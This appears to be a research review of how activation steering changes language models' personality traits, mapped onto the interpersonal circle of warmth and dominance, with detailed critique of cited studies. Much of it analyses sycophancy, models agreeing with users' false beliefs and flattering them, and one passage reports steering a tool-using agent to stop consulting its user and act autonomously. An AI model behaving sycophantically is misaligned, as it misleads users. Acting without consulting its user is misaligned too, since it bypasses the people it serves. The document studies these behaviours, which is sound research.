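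*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports the same gap, since removing the geometric overlap with Gram–Schmidt hardly changed behaviour. This is not very surprising for the Big Five, because those directions were already nearly at right angles. If every pair of five directions has a cosine of 0.3, which corresponds to the 97% effective rank at the lower end of the paper's range, Gram–Schmidt leaves the first direction unchanged and turns the fifth by only 26 degrees. Steering along the new fifth direction still moves the model 90% as far along the original one, so the model should behave much as before. The result would be more informative for the paper's ad hoc set of traits, which overlapped more.

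### What orthogonalisation does to a trait on a circle

If traits lie on a circle, orthogonalising a trait's direction can change which trait it represents. Removing the warmth from the warm-submissive direction, at 315 degrees, leaves only a dominance component of −0.71, and scaling this back to full length gives pure submission, at 270 degrees. A developer who wanted an accommodating model without the extra warmth would get an unassertive one.

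Orthogonalisation within the plane can only exchange some side effects for others. Before orthogonalisation, steering towards warm submission raised warmth by 0.71 and had no effect on cold submission, the socially inhibited style at 225 degrees. Afterwards, it had no effect on warmth but raised cold submission by 0.71. The side effects remain because the squared effects of a push on eight evenly spaced traits add up to 4 at every angle.

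The problem is worse with three or more traits, because a plane can hold only two perpendicular directions. If warmth and dominance are the first two, Gram–Schmidt removes the third trait's entire component in the plane. This leaves only noise and whatever was specific to that trait or to the prompts used to extract it. If 59% of the direction's variance was in the plane, the remainder has 0.64 of the original length, and restoring full length amplifies it by a factor of more than 1.5.

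This may be one reason why orthogonalised directions produce worse text. Fluency scores fell from 4.9 to 3.8 for steering extraversion up and from 4.3 to 3.6 for steering it down. Bhandari and colleagues think orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs to write fluently. Amplified noise could also make the text less fluent. Their baseline scores come from the 2025 paper, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the two experiments.

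They also tried an order-dependent method, in which the direction for conscientiousness lowered Llama's conscientiousness by 3.00 points and the direction for extraversion lowered its extraversion by 3.13. They attribute these reversals to the order in which the method processes the traits. A simpler explanation for at least one of them is a flipped sign. Their measure of how much of the original signal each direction retained goes as low as exactly −1.00, which suggests that a direction came out backwards, and standard software for QR decomposition, the calculation used here, can flip signs. I would not take these reversals as evidence about how the traits are related.

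### Do the side effects match the correlations in people?

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared the effects of steering with a theory of how the Big Five traits correlate in people. They used a 120-item personality inventory to generate everyday scenarios and asked 13 models what they would do in each. They steered every model towards and away from each trait, raising the strength in ten equal steps from zero. A separate classifier for each trait scored the answers.

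In the Big Two theory, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism go together, and so do extraversion and openness. The theory therefore predicts, for four pairs of traits, whether raising one raises or lowers the other. Blas and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it held when they steered each of the two traits in both directions.

| Pair | Predicted sign | Models that matched, out of 13 |
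| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 10 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | positive | 4 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | negative | 1 |

In total, 24 of the 52 cases matched (46%), and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. However, the criterion is strict, because a case matches only if all four signs do. If each sign were a coin toss, only about 3 of the 52 cases would match. The models therefore resemble people more than would be expected by chance, though not as closely as the theory requires.

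The last row also counts against a pure general factor of desirability, which predicts that conscientiousness and neuroticism will move in opposite directions. They clearly moved in opposite directions in the Llama table above. The results may differ because a nervous answer to a practical scenario can also be a careful one.

These results show only the signs of the changes, so they can't test the exact numbers the circle predicts. Blas and colleagues' measure of "leakage" averages correlations, although they describe it as how far the other traits move per unit of steering. If two traits rise in step with the steering, one by a tenth of a point and the other by two points, the measure counts them equally.

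### Steering two traits at once

The cosine rule also predicts that when a developer adds two directions together, traits less than 90 degrees apart should strengthen each other and traits more than 90 degrees apart should weaken each other. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs from a list of 19 traits, such as assertive, sarcastic, agreeable and talkative. They used the greatest strength they had tested for both traits in each pair.

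A pair counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed high while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20.

| Outcome | Pairs | Average cosine between the two directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
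| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

The cosine rule fails for the destructive pairs. Their directions were the most similar on average, so the rule predicts that they would strengthen each other most. Zeng and colleagues call cosine similarity "useful but insufficient".

Too much steering may explain part of this. At a cosine of 0.24, adding the second direction pushes the activations 24% further along the first, and the combined push is 1.57 times as long as either alone. If the model is already close to the point where its text breaks down, two similar pushes could ruin both traits. But the combined push for an average constructive pair is almost as long, at 1.50 times. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random directions of the same length. Testing them would show whether any push of that size does the same damage.

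The model's starting point predicts the outcomes better than the cosine does. Three of the 19 traits were already strong without steering. None of the 51 pairs that included one of them was destructive, compared with 40 of the other 120. A trait the model shows by default can stay high regardless of the added direction, so a "constructive" result doesn't necessarily mean that the two directions worked well together.

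Feng and colleagues also combined directions, and two of their combinations happen to be the axes of the interpersonal circle. "Outgoing" plus "compassionate" corresponds to warmth, and "outgoing" minus "compassionate" corresponds to dominance. Both combinations changed extraversion and agreeableness as intended. Feng and colleagues could have tested the circle with little extra work by also scoring the same answers for arrogance and deference.

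A different approach is to extract the direction for a combination of two traits from text that shows both. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this and then measures how much of the combined direction is explained by the directions for the separate traits. The same test on a word like "gregarious" would show whether the model represents that trait as a sum of warmth and dominance.

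### Could the scoring create a general factor?

A halo effect occurs when a rater who likes one thing about a person rates everything else about them more highly. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the study by Bhandari and colleagues, may have rated this way. In the study's Llama table, every effect of steering openness is a multiple of a tenth. Steering conscientiousness or agreeableness gives multiples of a ninth, and steering extraversion or neuroticism gives multiples of an eighth. The standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire has ten questions on openness, nine on each of the next two traits and eight on each of the last two. The judge therefore seems to have scored all five traits from answers to questions about the steered one. A few remarks about art, for example, give it little basis for rating neuroticism except a general impression.

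Feng and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. This supports the judge's ratings of the trait each answer was meant to show, but it doesn't address halo effects, because the comparison covered one trait at a time and people have halo effects too.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model that could use tools. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering towards autonomy reduced this to 5%, and the model used web search and code far more. Each of the directions for five traits mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference. The direction for persistence, for example, changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. This evidence relies less on general impressions, so a judge's halo effect is a less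 likely explanation. But the measures may still overlap, since an agent that stops asking questions will look both more autonomous and less deferential.

Damaged text could also produce a general factor, because garbled answers look less open, less conscientious and less agreeable at once. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that one method of steering emotions made Llama express the intended emotion in 73% of answers at moderate strength and 92% at high strength, while fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5. They treat such cases as failures of the method and keep only methods that average at least 4. By that standard, many of the attempts to lower a trait in the Big Five experiment fail. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), answers steered away from openness scored 3.8 for fluency, and about 2.8 after orthogonalisation.

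### What a full scale hides

Scales with fixed limits distort cross-effects in two opposite ways. One is that strong steering makes them look too large. Suppose a score follows 3 + 2 tanh *x*, which levels off near 1 and 5, and steering moves the target trait from *x* = −2 to 2 and another trait from −1 to 1. The scores change by 3.9 and 3.0 points, so a cross-effect half as large as the intended change looks almost four fifths as large. Bhandari and colleagues' effects of around 3 points out of a possible 4 are in this range. "As large as the intended change" is therefore a fair description of the scores but may overstate how strongly the underlying traits are linked.

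Feng and colleagues held a push towards "outgoing" constant in Qwen and varied the push towards "compassionate". Each added unit of the second push raised agreeableness by 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by only 0.6, a ratio of 0.11. They conclude that the two directions are causally independent. But the result fits the interpersonal circle equally well, because the positions of the two traits on the human circle predict a ratio of 0.07.

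However, agreeableness started at about 91, which left little room for any push to raise it. Their other results suggest that this hid a cross-effect:

| Push towards compassion | Agreeableness without the outgoing push | Agreeableness with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |

Steering the model to be more outgoing appears not to change its agreeableness when its compassion is at the normal level. When compassion is low enough to leave room for agreeableness to rise, the same steering raises agreeableness by 13.5 points. These results come from two experiments, but both use the same scoring method and, apparently, the same layer. If the results are comparable, the traits are not independent.

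High starting scores can also create a general factor. Qwen scored 93.5 for dependability and 96.1 for calm before any steering, so an upward push could hardly raise either. If other assistants start out similarly, most of the difference between an upward and a downward push comes from the downward one. Pushing the model out of its default character might lower all its desirable traits together, whichever trait the researcher chose to steer. Reporting upward and downward pushes separately would show how much of the general factor arises this way.

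### When effects don't grow in a straight line

The cosine rule assumes that doubling the steering strength doubles its effects. This is a reasonable approximation for the steered trait. Blas and colleagues found that a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation in that trait's score in 96% of cases, but in only 56% of cases for the other traits. Some of those other traits may not have changed, leaving only noise for the line to fit. Others may have risen and then fallen, in which case no single number describes the effect of steering on them.

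Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B when it had to choose among fixed answers about its personality. As they changed the steering strength, the model moved from one answer to the next at uneven intervals. Some of this unevenness comes from the answer format, which allows only a few positions.

Side effects may also depend on where researchers add the direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) suggests that the usual method amplifies unrelated noise because it changes the model's combined activations. Changing only three attention heads, small components that the paper found to control persona and style, kept the text considerably more coherent. If this method also shrank the cross-effects among the Big Five, much of the general factor would be an artifact of how the model was steered.

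The effects of steering also depend on the prompt. When Frising and Balcells added a character description to the prompt, the model kept to the description and steering no longer changed its answers. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also found that steering the same trait had different effects under different personas. Cross-effects measured on the default assistant may therefore not apply once a developer gives the model a character to play.

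## Is sycophancy a form of warmth, a form of submission, or neither?

On the interpersonal circle, sycophancy would most obviously belong in the overly accommodating octant, at 315 degrees. If it does, it should rise with warmth, fall with dominance and be the opposite of cold dominance, at 135 degrees.

Sycophancy could also plausibly sit nearby at 0 degrees, if it is simply too much warmth, or at 270 degrees, if it is too much submission. The table shows how much a push of size 1 should change sycophancy in each case, according to the cosine rule.

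| Push towards | Sycophancy at 0° (warm) | Sycophancy at 315° (warm-submissive) | Sycophancy at 270° (submissive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm (0°) | +1 | +0.71 | 0 |
| Warm-dominant (45°) | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Dominant (90°) | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Cold-dominant (135°) | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Submissive (270°) | 0 | +0.71 | +1 |

Making a model warmer can't show whether sycophancy is a form of warmth or a form of submission, because sycophancy should rise in both cases. Making the model more dominant can show this, but researchers have nearly always changed warmth instead.

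### Training models to be warmer

In a study first released in 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the new answers. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

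The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Warmth therefore increased agreement with false beliefs, as the circle predicts whether sycophancy is at 0 or 315 degrees.

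However, most of the 11-point gap isn't due to sycophancy. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user had expressed no belief, so only the remaining 4 points or so come from agreeing with the user. Answering a neutral medical question wrongly is neither warm nor submissive, so the training must also have changed something outside the circle. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the change wasn't in general ability.

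To check whether any further training would have had this effect, the researchers also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. If the traits form a circle, cold training should reduce sycophancy as much as warm training increases it. Two of the three cold models stayed close to their originals, which doesn't fit that well. But the cold answers were emotionally neutral rather than hostile, so cold training may have changed the models' warmth less than warm training did.

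The two styles may also differ in dominance. The cold answers were "direct, concise and emotionally neutral", and directness can sound assertive. The warm ones used validating language, which is close to sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the styles may differ in more than warmth.

Dominance may play a part in one of their results. The gap between warm and original models narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, and grew to 11.9 when they expressed sadness. People tend to respond to submission with dominance, and a model that did the same would be less likely to give in. But this was only one of eight social contexts, and nobody scored the answers for dominance.

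### Steering against sycophancy also removes warmth

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, warm without making it sycophantic. They tested it on questions with two possible answers. The sycophancy score is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer, and the warmth score is the percentage on which it preferred a very warm answer to a very cold one.

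| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised and set to a fixed level | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy reduced warmth almost as much as it reduced sycophancy. Also steering towards warmth hardly helped. Orthogonalisation recovered some of the lost warmth, but even the best version was much less warm than the unsteered model.

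The overlap can't come from warm training answers that endorsed users' mistakes. To find the warmth direction, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of answers ranging from very cold to very warm, and used only the very cold and very warm ones. All the answers in a set were supposed to make the same claims and agree or disagree with the user to the same extent. In 503 sets the user was wrong. GPT-6 Astra checked these and found no answer that endorsed the user's belief. The very warm answers were 7.7 words longer on average than the very cold ones, so the direction may partly represent length.

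The drop in warmth also gives some support to the idea that sycophancy and cold dominance are opposites. A warmth score of 26.5 means the model preferred the very cold answer almost three quarters of the time, and some of those answers expressed contempt, which is cold and dominant. Damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because random choices would score about 50.

But the choice of answers may partly explain this result. If the cold extreme is contemptuous and the warm extreme is patient and tactful, the "warmth" direction may run from cold dominance to warm submission instead of from cold to warm. It would then overlap more with any trait at 315 degrees.

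If the traits lie on a circle, steering one should change the other about as much as the reverse. The effects here look asymmetrical, but the experiment could have missed a symmetrical effect. Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, while steering towards warmth left sycophancy at 84.5. Ogasawara and colleagues note that sycophancy was already close to its ceiling, and steering towards warmth raised warmth itself by only 4.5 points. A symmetrical effect would have raised sycophancy by only about 4 points, which would be hard to detect. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test questions and an uncertainty of at least 5 points either way.

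The ceiling on sycophancy scores seems to matter. After steering had lowered sycophancy to 46.0, the same push towards warmth raised it by 5.5 points, to 51.5, and raised warmth by 3.5. Steering the model away from warmth, without any other steering, would be a better test because sycophancy had plenty of room to fall. The published table doesn't include that case.

### What the orthogonalisation did

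Instead of using Gram–Schmidt, Ogasawara and colleagues keep the original sycophancy and warmth directions, *s* and *w*, and write the part of each activation that lies in their plane as

*p* *s* + *q* *w*

They then change *p* or *q* and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Changing *q* does not change *p*, so the two traits look independent in these coordinates.

But adding 1 to *q* adds *w* to the activation, as ordinary steering does. By these formulas, the improvement in warmth from 30.0 to 42.0 can't come from separating the directions. The pushes may have had different strengths, or the code may do something the formulas leave out. The method in the last row of the table differs because it sets *p* and *q* to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount, so the size of each push depends on where the activation started.

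The traits also remained entangled after the conversion. In a plot of the training examples, the region for warm answers that aren't sycophantic was nearly empty, although the dataset contained hundreds of warm answers that corrected the user. Llama 2 may therefore represent kind disagreement as partly sycophantic. Newer models might not, but the researchers left out warmth and sycophancy when they repeated their other experiments on Qwen 3 8B.

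### Agreeable characters agree more

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character's agreeableness using 40 questionnaire items, then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user expressed an opinion and asked for agreement.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user significantly more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model.

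Agreeableness lies at about 315 degrees on the human circle, so these correlations fit the warm-submissive position well. They don't show whether the warmth or the submission matters, because a critic and a mediator differ in both. The prompts also concerned matters of opinion, so agreeing did not necessarily mean saying something false.

A high correlation can accompany a small effect. Llama's average agreement score fell from 0.36 out of 1 without a character to 0.05 with one. A character one standard deviation more agreeable than average scored only about 0.07 higher. Whether Llama played a character therefore mattered much more than how agreeable the character was.

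*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering with directions for whole roles, which were not extracted to target sycophancy, can work about as well as steering with a direction that was. A devil's advocate contradicts people, so the role probably lies on the cold-dominant side of the circle. But a role includes many other traits, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dominance.

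### Does dominance reduce sycophancy?

No study seems to have steered a model's dominance or assertiveness and measured its sycophancy, or measured both while steering something else. So the prediction that would best distinguish warmth from warm submission is untested, and the indirect evidence that sycophancy is partly submissive is weak.

A 2026 experiment on Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B separated compliance from positive emotion. The compliance direction was the average of the vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, and the positive direction was the average of those for happy, loving and proud. Adding the compliance direction made Qwen endorse more delusional claims, bad business ideas and pseudoscience, and raised its share of sycophantic answers from about 20% to 80%. In Gemma, the share rose from about 17% to 62%.

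After the experimenters removed the part of compliance that lay along the positive direction, the remainder no longer increased sycophancy. They call this a reversal, but Qwen's rate was still about 18%, hardly different from 20%. The positive direction, by contrast, still increased sycophancy after they removed its overlap with compliance.

These results are the reverse of what the circle predicts for a trait at 315 degrees. Compliance had a cosine of 0.74 with positive emotion in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, an angle of about 43 degrees, which is close to the 45 degrees between warm submission and warmth. If compliance is at 315 degrees and positive emotion is at 0, then compliance with the warmth removed is pure submission, at 270 degrees, and warmth with the compliance removed is warm dominance, at 45. If sycophancy were at 315 degrees, adding the first direction should increase it and adding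 the second should have no effect. The results fit a position at 0 degrees, pure warmth, much better.

The comparison is loose, because pride isn't interpersonal warmth and compliance minus positive emotion may not be submission. The experimenters also extracted vectors for "submissive" and "deferential" but didn't use them for steering. Doing so would have been a more direct test.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring submission. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The table shows the average scores for 25 prompts.

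| Quality | Least sycophantic | Neutral | One step up | Most sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.00 | 1.60 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| Agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| Submissive language | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The first rewrite already had the maximum amount of flattery and no submissive language. Submission appeared only in the most extreme answers, some of which describe the speaker kneeling or bowing. Hedging, which might be expected from a submissive speaker, almost disappeared. On the human circle, enthusiasm is warm and dominant, so eager flattery may lie closer to 45 degrees than to 315.

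Llama wrote these answers when asked for more sycophancy, and they are often caricatures ("Dearest Supreme Being"). An assistant that drops a correct answer when a user objects may be submissive without sounding so, and a judge that looks for submissive wording would miss this submission.

### How sycophantic chatbots appear to people

People's ratings also suggest that sycophancy is more a form of warmth than of submission. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating a chatbot after reading one of its conversations. It measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Deference to authority was on the initial list of topics but did not form a separate factor.

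The readers also rated each chatbot's extraversion and agreeableness, which can be rotated into warmth and dominance. The table gives the resulting positions in two samples of almost 300 people. The distance from the centre would be 1 if the two ratings fully accounted for the score.

| Score | Angle, first sample | Angle, second sample | Distance, first sample | Distance, second sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
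| All sycophancy | 345° | 347° | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Uncritical agreement | 337° | 344° | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Obsequiousness | 350° | unclear | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Excitement | 354° | 344° | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Overall sycophancy lies on the submissive side of warmth, but closer to 0 degrees than to 315. Uncritical agreement is the most submissive part, though only slightly. The calculation assumes ratings of extraversion and agreeableness are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.3 would move overall sycophancy in the first sample from 345 to about 340 degrees, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption.

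The distances matter more than the angles. Squaring them shows that warmth and dominance account for about 29% of the differences in overall sycophancy in the first sample and 9% in the second. Some of the rest is measurement error, since the readers answered only two questions per personality trait. But some of it clearly reflects other traits, since more sycophantic chatbots seemed less trustworthy and less conscientious in both samples, and neither quality is part of the interpersonal circle.

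The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user. This probably strengthened the link with agreeableness, so chatbots without such instructions might be harder to place on the circle.

### Agreement, praise and truth

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models treat the different forms of sycophancy as one trait. They used simple arithmetic and facts that the models demonstrably knew, and extracted directions for three behaviours:

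- Sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim.
- Genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one.
- Sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2.

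Steering affected each behaviour separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other two changed by 1.0. The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that reducing one form of sycophancy won't necessarily reduce the others.

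A model could produce these results without a special mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Suppose it represents whether an answer agrees with the user as one number and whether the answer is true as another. If every kind of example is equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is (1, 1), agreement plus truth, and the direction for sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), agreement minus truth. These directions are at right angles. In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the answer is true, the second number hardly varies, so the directions coincide.

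This would also explain why steering changes sycophantic agreement but has little effect on genuine agreement. Steering towards agreement and away from truth makes the model accept false claims. When the user's claim is true, the two parts of the steering work against each other. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

On this account, agreement could have a place on the circle, but sycophancy could not. Warmth and dominance describe how a model treats a user. A model that politely agrees with two users treats both the same way, even if one of them is wrong, so no position on the circle can distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

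The result for praise is compatible with a circle, since praise at 45 degrees and agreement at 315 degrees would be at right angles. But the researchers added praise to answers independently of whether they agreed with the user, which removed any tendency for the two to occur together. In Rehani and colleagues' ratings, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 and 0.49. Models may be able to praise without agreeing but still usually do both. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position.

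How separate the forms of sycophancy are also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement with users' factual errors and agreement with their opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for these two forms had a cosine of 0.84, and each direction worked about equally well on both forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, each direction was much less effective on the other form. For example, the share of sycophantic answers about opinions varied by 59 points with the opinion direction but by only 19 with the factual one.

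### Which parts fit on the circle?

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesizes three routes to sycophancy, based on HEXACO, a personality model with six factors. They help to show what a single position on the circle would leave out. A model may give in because it is gentle and dependent, which is warm and submissive. It may seek approval through lively, insincere flattery, which sounds warm and perhaps dominant. Or it may avoid conflict out of anxiety, with hedged and cautious answers that needn't be warm. All three involve flexibility, a willingness to yield, so submission may matter more than the wording of sycophantic answers suggests.

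Flattery and enthusiasm fit best near warmth, possibly on its dominant side. Yielding to the user is the best candidate for the warm-submissive octant, although the evidence comes mostly from agreeableness, which combines warmth with submission. Insincerity and disregard for truth lie outside the plane of warmth and dominance, and HEXACO likewise puts sincerity under a separate factor, honesty–humility. Anxiety also lies mostly outside the plane. Sun and colleagues found that lowering arousal often reduced agreement, which also suggests that warmth and dominance aren't enough to describe sycophancy.

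A control that adjusts interpersonal warmth and little else would help test this. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) may have found part of one in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They compared eight pairs of guarded and eager replies and picked out one of the 9,216 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B's ninth layer, counting from zero. Increasing its activation made a fictional texting partner more distant. Three model raters scored distance from 1 to 5, and their average scores rose from about 1.1 without steering to between 2.6 and 3.0 with it. Changing random neurons in the same layer by the same amount produced scores of 2.0 or less.

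Steering the neuron didn't obviously make the character less truthful. When asked for 9 times 6, it sometimes replied "Who cares about math", but every number it gave was right. There were only a handful of trials, though, and the unsteered character was already so warm that steering it to be warmer made almost no difference. The experiment therefore shows little about the effect of adding warmth, which is the case developers care about.

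Chawla and Dhiman did not score sycophancy, but their neuron could help show where it lies on the circle. The eager replies are enthusiastic and the guarded ones aloof, so the neuron may move replies along a line from 45 to 225 degrees. If so, adjusting it should change sycophancy if sycophancy is a form of warmth, at 0 degrees, but not if it is warm submission, at 315 degrees, which is at a right angle to the line. Testing the neuron on questions where the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong would also distinguish a change in agreement from a change in accuracy.

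## How could a model's character be steered and scored on a circle?

Placing a model on the circle requires scores for traits all the way round it. Researchers already score models on long lists of traits, but they usually treat each score as a separate result. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored leading models on 144 traits with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. All the models scored high on systematic, methodical and analytical, and low on traits such as remorseful and sycophantic. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents an open-source toolkit that uses AI annotators to measure the personality traits models show.

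The longest list is in Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tests 809 behaviours in simulated conversations and classes each as beneficial or harmful. It ran six conversations per behaviour with each of ten models, 48,540 in total. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour but by only 15.9 in how often they showed beneficial behaviour. Scores for beneficial behaviour therefore can't replace scores for harmful behaviour, which is a reason to measure opposite traits separately.

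Researchers could still find links between traits in separate scores for many models, such as those in AA-PersonalityBench, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. For example, they could check whether warmer models also flatter more. With ten models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and models from the same company are hardly independent. The correlation also wouldn't show what happens when a developer changes one model. If some companies train for warmth and against flattery, the two could correlate negatively across models even though making any one model warmer increases its flattery.

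### Four numbers for eight scores

Psychologists summarise a person's scores on the eight octants with the structural summary method, which fits a cosine curve to them:

score at angle *θ* ≈ *e* + *a* cos(*θ* − *δ*)

The elevation *e* is the average of the eight scores. The amplitude *a* is the height of the curve's peak above that average and measures how distinct the person's style is. The angle *δ* is where the peak falls and identifies the style. A fourth number, *R*², is the share of the variation among the eight scores that the curve accounts for.

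If the octants are 45 degrees apart, no fitting software is needed. Multiply each score *s* by the cosine of its angle, add up the results and divide by 4 to get a warmth coordinate *X*. Do the same with sines to get a dominance coordinate *Y*. Then

*a* = √(*X*² + *Y*²)

*R*² = 4*a*² / Σ(*s* − *e*)²

and *δ* is the direction of the point (*X*, *Y*) from the centre.

The table applies this to two imaginary models, scored from 1 to 5.

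| Octant | Model A | Model B | Curve fitted to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (warm) | 3.71 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 45° (warm-dominant) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| 90° (dominant) | 2.29 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 135° (cold-dominant) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| 180° (cold) | 2.29 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 225° (cold-submissive) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| 270° (submissive) | 3.71 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 315° (warm-submissive) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.38 |

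Model A has an elevation of 3. Its coordinates are *X* = 0.71 and *Y* = −0.71, so its amplitude is 1 and its angle is 315 degrees. The squared deviations from the average add up to 4, which makes *R*² equal to 1. The curve therefore passes through all eight scores, and the elevation, amplitude, angle and *R*² describe them completely.

Model B has the same angle but an elevation of 3.125, an amplitude of only 0.25 and an *R*² of 0.29. It is as accommodating as Model A without being warmer or more submissive than average. The curve doesn't show this, because it puts the warm-submissive score at 3.38 instead of 4 and the warm and submissive scores above their real values. Eight random scores would also give an *R*² of 0.29 on average, because a cosine curve fits almost any eight numbers to some extent. About one random profile in 20 reaches 0.70.

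A developer who looked only at the angle would push both models towards cold dominance. If the cosine rule holds, a push of size 1 returns all of Model A's scores to 3. In Model B it also lowers the warm-submissive score to 3, but it reduces warmth to 2.29 and raises cold dominance to 4, which makes an overly accommodating model vindictive. Model B needs a control that lowers only its warm-submissive score.

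Low amplitude also makes the angle unreliable. If each octant score has a standard error of 0.2, each coordinate has a standard error of 0.1, and the angle is uncertain by about 6 degrees for Model A and 23 degrees for Model B. Two weakly expressed styles can therefore appear in different octants by chance.

Elo ratings show only relative standing, because a contestant wins points from an opponent. If traits compete within a model, the model's average score, or elevation, is fixed in advance and carries no information. If models compete on each trait, the angle shows only how a model differs from its rivals, so a friendly model among friendlier ones would appear cold.

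The shortcut formulas also assume the octants are evenly spaced, which they usually aren't in human questionnaires. A researcher who has estimated the real angles of a model's octants can instead run an ordinary regression of the scores on the cosines and sines of those angles.

### Steering towards an angle

The same geometry gives a recipe for steering. If *w* is a model's warmth direction and *d* its dominance direction, the direction for a style at angle *δ* is

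*v* = cos *δ* · *w* + sin *δ* · *d*

A developer who wants a tactful, deferential assistant would choose 315 degrees and add 0.71*w* − 0.71*d* to the activations. One slider could set the angle and another the strength, and the developer would need two trait directions instead of eight.

The recipe works only if *w* and *d* have equal lengths. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits at once, reports that the lengths of trait vectors vary substantially between layers and that the longest vectors can dominate a sum. If *d* were twice as long as *w*, a mixture meant for 315 degrees would point to 297, closer to pure submission. The error would also vary between layers, because the longest vector isn't the same at every layer.

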